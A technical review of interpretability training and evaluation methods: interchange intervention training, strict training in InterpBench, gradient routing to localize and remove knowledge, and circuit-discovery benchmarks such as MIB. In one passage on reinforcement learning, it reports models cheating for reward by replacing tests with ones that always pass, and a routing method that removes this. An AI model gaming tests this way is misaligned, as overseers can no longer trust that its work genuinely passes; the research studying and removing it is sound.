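Unlike an attention loss, the loss in interchange intervention training measures a head's effect on the output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method to make a network follow an algorithm that a researcher has written down in advance. Gradient routing is a looser alternative for when researchers cannot write down the algorithm but can label the relevant data.

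### Swapping activations between two inputs

Suppose a model reads two words, each of them "true" or "false", and should answer "true" only if both words are "true". The desired algorithm fits in a small causal graph. Variable V₁ holds the first word, V₂ holds the second, and the output is "V₁ and V₂". A researcher who wants head 1 to carry the first word and head 2 the second maps V₁ to head 1 and V₂ to head 2. A training step then goes as follows:

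1. Pick two inputs, a base such as (false, true) and a source such as (true, false).
2. Compute the graph's output for the base, but with V₁ set to its value on the source. Both variables are now true, so the output is "true".
3. Run the network on the source and save head 1's output. Then run the network on the base, with the saved output in place of head 1's own.
4. Penalize the network if it does not answer "true".

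The correct answer to each unmodified input is "false". The network passes only if the swapped head carries over the first word and the rest of the network retains the second.

Geiger and colleagues give actual weights for a network of this size. It has two hidden units instead of heads, but the arithmetic would be the same for two heads that each attend mostly to one word and slightly to the other. With 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", the network computes

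head 1 = 0.45 × first word + 0.05 × second word

head 2 = 0.05 × first word + 0.50 × second word

score = head 1 + head 2 − 1

and answers "true" if the score is positive. It gets all four inputs right:

| Input | Head 1 | Head 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 |

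In the swap described above, head 1 contributes 0.45 and head 2 contributes 0.50. The score is −0.05, so the network outputs "false" where the graph requires "true". The network normally classifies (true, true) correctly only because each head also carries a little information about the other head's word. Its perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reveal this dependence. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two heads to swap, and the network's output matches the graph's in 26 of these 32 cases, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

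The cross-entropy for the failed swap is ln(1 + e^0.05), or 0.72. After one gradient step on it, the main weights of the two heads rise to 0.5012 and 0.5512, and the score becomes

score = 1.0231 × head 1 + 1.0256 × head 2 − 0.9488

The same swap now scores 0.13, and the network matches the graph in all 32 cases. The loss on this swap is still 0.63, so a network can match the graph without reaching zero loss. Geiger and colleagues also prove that zero loss over all pairs guarantees a match.

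In general, if G is the graph, N the network, V a variable and Π(V) the component mapped to it, the loss for base inputs b and source inputs s is

swap loss = sum over b and s of Loss(G(b, with V from s), N(b, with Π(V) from s))

The gradient flows back through both the base and source runs, so weights below the swapped component receive updates from each. Weights above it are also updated. The loss therefore trains where the head attends, what it copies, and how later layers use the copied information. Like an attention loss, it targets a particular head.

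### Readable information and used information

The three case studies of Geiger and colleagues used larger networks, but none mapped a variable to an attention head. In one, an image-recognition network sees four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit points to one of the other three, and the network must name the digit it points to. The researchers mapped each digit to a quadrant of an early layer and tested the network on combinations missing from its training data:

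| Training | Correct answers | Correct after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| With classifiers that read each digit from its quadrant | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| With extra images made by exchanging quadrants | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |

In the second row, a loss on reading the digits changed neither score. This is relevant to per-layer supervision, which also trains a model to make information readable from its inner layers. The network and task are very different from Kerce's, but the result shows that training a network to make information readable need not change how it uses that information.

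The good result in the last row depended on also swapping digits between different quadrants. Without those swaps, accuracy was 0.09%.

The opposite gap appeared in the language model BERT, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on extra sentences built by exchanging phrases, BERT answered perfectly but had very low accuracy after swaps. Interchange training brought both accuracies close to 100% when the researchers mapped the variable to the vector above the verb in layer 6 or later, but it worked less well in earlier layers. A component's position therefore still limits which role it can learn. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) also notes that results can vary with the mapping. Mapping a variable to a whole vector is common, and *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such interventions,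 illustrates the method with the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2.

### Requiring the other heads to do nothing

The swap loss never intervenes on components without a role, so they can still affect the answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, illustrate this with a network of three components that should compute 3x + 2, only one of which has a role. Suppose that this component outputs 3x + 2 and the others output x and −x. For a base of 1 and a source of 4, the results are:

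| Component swapped | Sum | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| The one with the role | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| The one that outputs x | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |

The network passes the ordinary test in the second row, although two components that should be idle are active and happen to cancel. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which also swaps components without a role (here U) and requires the answer to stay correct for the base:

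strictness loss = sum over b and s of Loss(correct answer for b, N(b, with U from s))

A third loss trains the network to answer ordinary inputs correctly.

They used this strict version to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers for testing methods that search for circuits. For 85 of them, the causal graph came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. The programs do tasks such as reversing words or detecting spam by its keywords. The researchers gave the new transformers up to four heads per layer, so that some could have no role, and mapped each head of the compiled model to a random head in the same layer.

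Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until each passed every swap of both kinds on validation data. For comparison, they also trained models with the weight of the strictness loss set to zero and everything else the same. Components without a role often had a large effect on the answer in these comparison models but almost none in the main models, where nearly all components with a role had a clear effect. This is good evidence that the strictness loss causes the separation.

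The random mapping also shows that a researcher can assign a function to a head instead of searching afterwards for the head that performs it. The researcher can choose any head within a layer, but in these experiments the compiled program determined the layer.

### Mean and zero ablation of the strict models

Swaps are a weak test of a model trained to pass swaps, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with mean and zero ablation. The entries below are the percentages of answers that changed when they intervened on one component at a time, for components with and without a role in four of the tasks:

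| Task | Swap: role | Swap: no role | Mean: role | Mean: no role | Zero: role | Zero: no role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make abbreviations | 100 | 0 | 79 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| Detect spam | 100 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0–10 |
| Share of "x" so far | 100 | 0–9 | 71–80 | 0–9 | 72–97 | 0–43 |
| Compare open and close marks | 71–99 | 0 | 61–76 | 0 | 82–98 | 0–100 |

The separation between components with and without a role held under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, it held in about half of the 16 tasks and failed badly in a few. Zeroing one component without a role changed every answer in the last task, while zeroing a component with a role changed nothing in spam detection.

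Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely faithful to the models, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. The strictness loss allows a component to add the same amount on every input, since swapping one input's amount for another's then changes nothing. Zeroing the component removes this constant, which the rest of the network may need.

A harder test is to ablate all components without a role at once. Under mean ablation, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it fell to 53% and 0%, although most answers in the 0% task were off by less than 0.25. Gupta and colleagues note that ablating many components at once can push a model into conditions that did not occur in training. But replacing constant outputs with their averages would change nothing, so the outputs of some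 of these components must still vary with the input in ways that together affect accuracy.

This could happen because the training procedure swapped only one component without a role at a time, so two such components could back each other up and pass. For 69 later models, the researchers discouraged such backups by swapping each of these components with 50% probability at each step, often several together. This strict version is one of the few training methods aimed directly at redundancy and self-repair.

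### From compiled programs to language

Each InterpBench model performs a single task. A head can therefore be localized and necessary, but testing whether it is selective would require a second task that should remain unharmed. The models are also tiny, and the researchers knew the complete algorithm beforehand. Even then, the losses constrain only whole heads, so a head can fulfill its role through where it attends, what it copies, or both.

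The only model with a language task completes sentences such as one in which John gives Mary a drink. In its causal graph, the first step finds the repeated name, the second passes it on as a name to avoid, and the third raises the scores of all other names. The model has six layers of four heads each, but Gupta and colleagues mapped each step to an entire layer, so this result does not show that one can assign such a step to a single head.

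The mapped layers acquired strong causal roles. Swapping a component with a role changed between 48% and 100% of the answers, while swapping one without a role changed at most 0.1%. In the ordinary GPT-2 small, swapping components of the known name circuit changed 2.8% of the answers on average, and swapping the others changed 0.9%. The two models differ too much in size and training to attribute this contrast to the losses alone, but it shows that a trained circuit can be much more clearly separated from the rest of the model than one found after training.

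### Routing gradients by data

Nobody can write down a causal graph for everything a model does with a subject such as virology. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which data trains which part of the network instead. For each training example, the researcher supplies a mask m for selected activations. The network replaces an activation a with

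m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the network's output does not change. The gradient that passes back through the activation is multiplied by m. If it was 0.3, a mask of 1 leaves it at 0.3 and a mask of 0 removes it. Routing virology to a region means setting the mask to 0 outside that region whenever the model trains on virology, and to 1 everywhere for other text.

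Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they ablated these neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general web text, and finally retrained it on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge would return. The losses were:

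| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Ablation alone did slightly more damage to general text than to virology, scoring 0.47 on the selectivity measure of Barez and colleagues, where 0.5 means no selectivity. After repair and retraining, the remaining damage scored 0.85. The neurons contained something that the model could not quickly recover for virology, but the model also used them for all text. The repair used general text, which could explain part of the final difference.

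The second row shows that the effect extends beyond the routed tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region has features for some virology, those features also reduce the error on related text, which leaves little gradient for other regions to learn the same thing. Absorption makes use of gradient starvation, and it means that labels need not cover all the relevant data.

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, routing reduced performance on text the model was still supposed to handle well, in proportion to the amount of data routed. The results are also sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights.

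### Reserving one head in every layer

Most gradient routing experiments reserve feed-forward neurons, but Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also reserved attention heads in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 heads, along with 64 feed-forward neurons, for a subject they wanted to remove later. Text labeled as being about that subject updated only the reserved parameters. For some of the other text, they set the reserved parameters to zero so that the model would learn to work without them. The remaining text, which could include unlabeled examples of the subject, trained all parameters normally.

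A model with 254 million parameters was trained on Wikipedia with some of its parameters reserved for biology, and these were zeroed after training. For comparison, one model was trained without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high number means the model is bad at the subject, and a negative number means it is better than the ordinary model.

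| Subject | Biology removed from data | Related subjects also removed | Reserved parameters zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The reserved parameters are reasonably selective by this measure, since zeroing them does little harm to general knowledge. It is less clear how much they contribute. Even before Shilov and colleagues zeroed them, the model's penalty on biology was 85%, so the reserved head and neurons had learned the subject far less well than an ordinary model does. The model learned biology considerably better when fewer gradients were masked.

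Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues mask those of the activations. Masking an activation's gradient also cuts off the gradient to everything below it, but the data can still update the matrix that projects the result into the residual stream. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained with Cloud and colleagues' method finished with about the same losses as the model trained without biology articles had reached after 20% of its training.

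In a separate test, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish, reserved some of the parameters for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish unlabeled. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, the rest of a 64-million-parameter model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the test covered only models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

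These experiments come closest to using gradient routing to assign a role to a head in a language model. But the researchers always zeroed the heads and neurons together, so the results do not show what the heads contribute. The training also assigns a reserved head a topic rather than an operation. A head reserved for biology could copy species names, link verbs to their subjects in biology articles, or do almost nothing while the neurons store the facts.

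### Removable modules in larger models

Two studies from 2026 use larger models but route data to added feed-forward modules, leaving the heads shared. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They aimed to match models trained without the data for the removed subjects. Their measure is the share of an ordinary model's training computation that would give the same loss, so 1 means equal performance. In a small model with modules for different story topics, the averages were:

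| Method | Shared core | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

A model that never saw the removed topics scores 0.78, because most of what predicts one children's story also predicts another. A value of 0.77 is therefore not a sign of weak removal.

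Routed modules also stayed close to filtered training at larger sizes, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. With complete labels, adding small trainable adapters to a finished model worked about as well as routing. When only half the data in an 800-million-parameter experiment had labels, removed subjects scored 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. The researchers suspect that absorption explains this gap but have not tested that directly. They also do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation.

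Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Models sometimes earn a reward by cheating, for example by replacing a test with one that always passes. They added two adapters to each feed-forward block, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an answer as cheating, only the adapter to be deleted learns from it. Both adapters learn from all other answers, except in a separate environment without opportunities to cheat, where only the adapter to be kept is trained.

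In an arithmetic task, Qwen3-8B with both adapters cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting one adapter brought all cheating close to zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. A control with the same two adapters but no routing still cheated in about 22% of its answers after the same deletion. This comparison is stronger evidence for routing than a drop in cheating after deleting an adapter would be on its own.

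Ward and colleagues also had to change the optimizer, because Adam's rescaling of gradients would have canceled much of the intended difference between the adapters. They based the rescaling on the unmasked gradients. They tested models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, and one with 32 billion using recorded solutions. The 32-billion-parameter model also did not cheat once the adapter was removed, even when prompts encouraged it.

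### What each method requires in advance

The methods differ in how much a researcher has to specify before training, and in what remains open afterwards:

| Method | Specified before training | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer supervision | Nothing beyond the text | Which head does what |
| Attention-pattern supervision | A head and the positions it should attend to | What the head copies and whether the model uses it |
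| Interchange intervention training | A causal graph, a component for each variable, and pairs of inputs | What the other components do |
| Strict version | The same, plus the components that should not affect the task | Constant contributions and effects on other tasks |
| Gradient routing | A region and labels for some of the data | What the region computes |

The gates that Ferrao and colleagues used belong near the top of this table. They act on the network's activations and need no labels, but they do not assign a function to a particular head.

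A causal graph for a language model need not describe the whole model. It could contain a single variable that records whether a name was capitalized earlier in the text. A researcher could map this variable to one head, then take the head's output from a text with "Anna" and insert it into the same text with "anna". The model would be trained to capitalize the name the next time it appears. The strictness loss would penalize changes in capitalization when other heads' outputs are swapped, and the ordinary next-token loss would train everything else.

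Such a loss would assign capitalization to the chosen head much more directly than layer losses do, but the head could still perform other functions, so pronouns and verb agreement would still need separate ablation tests. The strictness loss could also hurt the model's performance, since it might be useful for many heads in a language model to respond to a capital letter.

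## Testing modularity claims with control models and benchmarks

A developer who trains a model with one of these signals and reports modular heads is making two claims. One is that the model needs those heads for one task and not for others, which ablations in that model can test. The other is that the signal caused this, which takes other models to test. The following procedure could confirm or refute both:

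1. Train three models from the same random weights, on the same text in the same order. The supervised model gets the signal and the control doesn't. A placebo model gets a signal of the same form with meaningless content. Repeat this with at least five sets of starting weights.
2. Choose several tasks that all three models do about equally well, and split the test sentences for each task into two halves.
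3. On the first half, find the heads that matter most for each task, separately in each model.
4. On the second half, replace the output of those heads with its mean or with their output on a matched sentence, and measure every task. Do the same with random heads, equal in number and from the same layers.
5. Put the effects on a common scale and compare the three models within each set.

The control is for detecting specialization that would have happened anyway, like that of the five mathematics heads in Llama, and the placebo is for detecting benefits that would come from any extra loss. In translation, for example, training a head to attend to the previous word helped about as much as training it to follow grammar. For gradient routing, a placebo could route randomly chosen documents. A placebo for per-layer supervision is harder to design. One option is to train each intermediate layer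 to predict the current token instead of the next one. Like per-layer supervision, this sends an extra gradient into every layer except the last, but it rewards preserving the current token's identity rather than predicting the next token.

### Finding and ablating the right heads

Steps 3 and 4 can go wrong even in a single model, as Huang (2026) shows in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Huang audited existing code for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small, where each attention block combines the outputs of its 12 heads through one matrix. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this matrix, when the slice already contained contributions from all 12 heads. The correct method zeroes the slice before the matrix. The two methods' results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.06), and they had none of their top five heads in common.

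With the corrected code, Huang gave the model four common words followed by the first three again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang picked the five most important heads using 100 such sequences, then measured their effects on another 100 to avoid exaggerating them. On the new sequences, zeroing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads from the whole model and 0.05 for random other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001.

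Small models have few heads to compare with the ablated ones. Ablating two of the six heads in a layer of Kerce's model leaves four, which form only six pairs for comparison. Even if ablating each of those pairs has a smaller effect, the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14, so convincing evidence has to come from several training runs.

When a group of heads is large, a random control set can overlap with it so much that the comparison is hard to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A random set from the same layers therefore had to overlap with the group, and the two shared 222 heads. Ablating the group removed 97.1% of the model's gain on repeated text, and ablating the random set removed 90.5%. Ablating an equally large set drawn from the heads outside the group removed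 only 2.9%, so the shared heads may explain most of the 90.5%.

Testing heads one at a time can miss a group that matters. In one model from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing any one of four first-layer heads lowered accuracy on a test task from 84% to between 60% and 83%. The four separate drops add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads at once lowered accuracy by 69 points, to 15%. Removing four other heads from that layer left accuracy at 85%. A head can't adjust to the removal of another head in the same layer, so redundancy is a likely reason for the large joint effect, though later layers may also have compensated for the loss of a single head.

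Self-repair can also lead a search to the wrong heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured the name movers of GPT-2 small and their backups as two groups. With ordinary replacement, the backups appeared to have a larger effect than the name movers, 0.74 compared with 0.14. When the researchers averaged over runs that held some later components at their normal values, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60. In a comparison of training signals, if the control has more self-repair than the supervised model, a simple search will more often miss the control's main heads and make the control look less modular than it is.

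Accuracy is a poor measure of ablation damage when it is near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small solved none of Huang's addition problems, so no ablation could lower its score. It solved 99.5% of the copying problems, where removing a head can greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing its answer. Log-probabilities and logit differences remain informative in both cases.

Huang used only zero ablation, which could produce a false difference between two models. If layer losses increased the constant part of some heads' outputs, zeroing those heads would do more damage in the supervised model even if they carried no more information than in the control model. Mean ablation avoids this error.

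### A selectivity index for a table of heads and tasks

Two models with different starting scores need a common scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the damage from replacing one group of heads by the damage from replacing all the heads under study. If m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, then

damage = (m normally − m with the group replaced) / (m normally − m with all heads replaced)

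Suppose m is normally 3, falls to 1 when the group is replaced, and falls to −1 when all heads are replaced. The damage is 2/4, or 0.5. In a less confident model where the three values are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the damage is also 0.5, although the raw drop is half as large.

Their measure of selectivity, which they call "net", subtracts the average damage to the other tasks:

selectivity index = min(1, damage to the target task) − mean of max(0, damage to each other task)

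The lower limit of 0 in the second term prevents an improvement on one task from canceling harm to another. Here is the index for invented damage values in a supervised model and its control:

| Model | Heads found for | Agreement | Name copying | Capitalization | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Agreement | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Supervised | Name copying | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.450 |
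| Supervised | Capitalization | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.600 |
| Control | Agreement | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| Control | Name copying | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Control | Capitalization | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.250 |

For the first row, the index is 0.60 − (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525. The index averages 0.53 for the supervised model and 0.23 for the control, a difference of 0.29.

Unlike the ratio of Barez and colleagues, this index gives a low score to heads that hardly matter for their own task. A model also doesn't score as modular just because it is fragile. If removing any group halved the model's performance on every task, the index would be 0. Like the ratio, the index depends on which other tasks the tester includes.

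Heads that are necessary for a task often fail such a test. In Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the heads ranked highest by one common method damaged the target task about as much as ablating those chosen by the best methods, on four of five tasks. But the index was negative on three tasks, because the method ranked the same heads highest for several of them. Ablating Huang's five heads lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.14 more than on addition, but this difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, it shrank to 0.06 (p = 0.27). The heads clearly mattered for copying, but Huang could not establish that they were selective for it.

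A single pair of models isn't enough to establish a difference of 0.29 either. Suppose four more pairs with other starting weights gave differences of 0.10, 0.24, −0.05 and 0.17. The mean would be 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.31, so chance could still explain the result. With enough pairs, the possible outcomes have different meanings:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
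| The supervised models have a higher index than both the controls and the placebos | The content of the signal made heads more modular |
| The supervised and placebo models both have a higher index than the controls | An extra loss helps, whatever its content |
| The supervised models suffer more damage on the target tasks, but the index is the same | The heads became more necessary but not more selective |
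| Differences are no larger than those between seeds | The signal has no effect, or one too small for this test |

### How search methods scored on InterpBench

The procedure depends on a method for finding the heads that perform a task, and researchers have built benchmarks for such methods. One benchmark, InterpBench, is useful here because Gupta and colleagues chose its models' circuits in advance.

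They tested five methods on the 16 main models. ACDC removes connections between components one at a time and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off, and has one version for whole components and another for single connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, without removing any. EAP-IG does the same but averages the gradients over several points between two inputs. Each method's score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one.

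ACDC did best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. ACDC beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison on a few circuits had found the two about equal. Plain EAP did poorly.

When Gupta and colleagues inspected the models, they found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right output. An example shows why this misleads plain EAP but not EAP-IG. Suppose the probability of the right answer is the sigmoid σ(x), and a connection sets x to 6 on the original input and −6 on the alternative one. Replacing the connection lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.002. EAP multiplies the change in x by the gradient at the original input:

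12 × 0.0025 = 0.03

The true effect is 0.995. The gradient at x = 6 is tiny because the curve is almost flat there. Averaging the gradient at x = −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6 and 6 gives 0.082, and 12 × 0.082 = 0.98, which is close to the true effect.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on its simple models is unlikely to succeed on a large language model.

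### MIB and its two tracks

*MIB*, a "Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has four tasks: the name task with Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and school science questions. It uses four ordinary language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B) and a small model in the style of InterpBench with a known circuit for the name task.

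In the first track, a method ranks all connections in a model, and the evaluation keeps only the top share k. Every other connection carries its value from a matched input with a different answer. With m again for the logit difference, the faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

f = (m of the circuit − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

A circuit that does as well as the full model has f = 1. A circuit can have f above 1 when it leaves out components that favor the wrong answer. For example, if m is −1 for the empty circuit, 3 for the full model and 5 for the circuit, f is 1.5.

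Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarize the curve with two metrics, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and values of f above 1 raise the score. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best and values of f above 1 count against a method. For example, a random ranking recovers almost nothing until half of the connections are included, and then f rises to 1. Its CMD is therefore about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, close to the 0.68–0.75 that Mueller and colleagues measured.

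One version of EAP-IG did best overall, with CMD scores between 0.00 and 0.22. Replacing each connection separately and measuring the exact effect was not always better than estimating it. The exact method scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, perhaps because the researchers could only run it on fewer examples, or because separate effects don't predict the joint effect. Methods that rank whole components scored 0.18 or worse, because the benchmark counts including a component as including all its outgoing connections. The resulting disadvantage for anyone interested in heads comes from this way of counting size.

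The second track tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as whether to carry the one in 17 + 25, within a model's vectors. Methods are scored by the accuracy of interchange interventions on the part of the vector they identify. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in the vector that make these interventions work. For the carry variable in Llama, its accuracy averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% in the best layer, compared with 35% and 45% for swapping the whole vector. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting vectors into interpretable parts, did no better than single coordinates.

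Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for the first track. On the name task in GPT-2, averaging the rankings of several methods gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best EAP-IG version. Another team dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This gave very good CMD scores on most tasks but did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45 compared with 0.14). No method scored best on both CPR and CMD.

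In the second track, one team extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions, which raised the average in Llama from 58% to 70% for finding which country a city is in. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

### Newer methods and doubts about the scores

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking to preserve the model's behavior at all circuit sizes at once. It leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matches the full model would score 1, so 5.6 is a large overshoot. Arora and colleagues point out that overshooting at some sizes can hide failures at others, and that CPR gives large circuits most of the weight. They instead propose a measure that counts how often the circuit prefers the right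 answer and spaces circuit sizes logarithmically.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* on 12 combinations of models and tasks. Their method did worse on CPR but much better on CMD, with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over the 12 combinations, against 1.0 for *Matryoshka attribution*. Removing the heads it found also damaged the target task more and other tasks less. They attribute such differences to the training objectives, since their method replaces the circuit and *Matryoshka attribution* replaces everything outside it.

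The wrong circuit can also score higher on faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits by faithfulness and by how often they gave the full model's answers on new prompts. For circuits found by four common methods in language models, the one with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the full model less often in 13–24% of pairs. The researchers also made circuits by editing known ones. On a task about comparing years, the error rate for these was 4% when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with those from other prompts and 53% when they replaced them with zeros. These results are another reason to avoid zero ablation and to check any circuit on new prompts before counting its parts.

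### Comparing models instead of methods

InterpBench and MIB score methods for searching a model, so a good score for EAP-IG on GPT-2 does not mean that GPT-2 is modular. Testing a training signal requires applying the same search method to different models, for example to compare how many connections the supervised model and the control need to reach the same faithfulness. Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models.

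Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, carried out such a comparison for a different signal. Starting from the same GPT-2 small checkpoint, Elimadi trained two models on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially, which makes a model resistant to small disturbances of its input vectors. Both then solved over 99% of the name problems. EAP-IG needed the following numbers of connections:

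| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a threshold of 70%, the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, but at 95% the adversarially trained model's circuit is eight times smaller. Anyone comparing a model trained with layer losses to a control should therefore report the whole curve of circuit size against threshold, or fix the threshold before looking at the results.

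The search method can also produce a false difference between models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, with 5% of connections kept, 17 of 59 circuits found by plain EAP had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the data used to find them, while all 69 found by EAP-IG were above 0.3. If layer losses flattened the gradients in a supervised model, as strict training may have done in InterpBench, plain EAP would return larger circuits for that model even if the true ones were the same size. Repeating the comparison with a method that makes actual replacements, such as ACDC, would reveal this error. One should also repeat each search on different samples and measure how many connections the resulting circuits share, as in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). This check is only informative for faithful circuits, because a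 method that always returned the same connections would show perfect overlap even if those connections were wrong.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to have smaller circuits. The method repeatedly cuts the weakest connections and trains a small adapter to restore the original output through the remaining ones. To test whether the search alone would produce equally small circuits, Senthil Kumar ran it with all weights frozen. The frozen version gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 task-model combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Each combination had three seeds, but the statistical tests treated only the 32 combinations as independent, which avoids overstating the evidence.

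Even in a fair comparison, a smaller circuit shows only that a function is more localized. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), small circuits reproduced some predictions almost fully, yet removing them left much of the predicted word's probability intact. Other parts of the network could evidently support the same word. Measuring circuit size therefore can't replace ablating the circuit and testing the model on the target task and on others.

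Researchers could use InterpBench to check the procedure before applying it to a new signal. A good test should find clear separation in the strictly trained models and less in the comparison models trained without the strictness loss. Each of these models does only one task, however, so they can't validate the part of the index that measures harm to other tasks. MIB's second track suits signals that assign a role. For example, if a head is trained to carry capitalization, researchers could swap its output between matched sentences in the supervised model, the control and the placebo, and compare how often each model's output changes as intended.

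Nobody seems to have published any of these tests for a model with layer losses, whether on MIB, on InterpBench or by circuit size at equal faithfulness. Kerce and Fox, whose architecture offers layer losses as an option, used their own head specialization score instead.

One obstacle is that small models can't do most of MIB's tasks. GPT-2 small scores 92% on the name task but 6% on the multiple-choice questions and 0% on addition, and Kerce's models are smaller still. A practical first experiment would follow Elimadi's design, training GPT-2 small further with and without layer losses and comparing the results on name copying and subject-verb agreement. If the results didn't differ, layer losses might still work when applied from the start of training, before the heads have acquired their roles.
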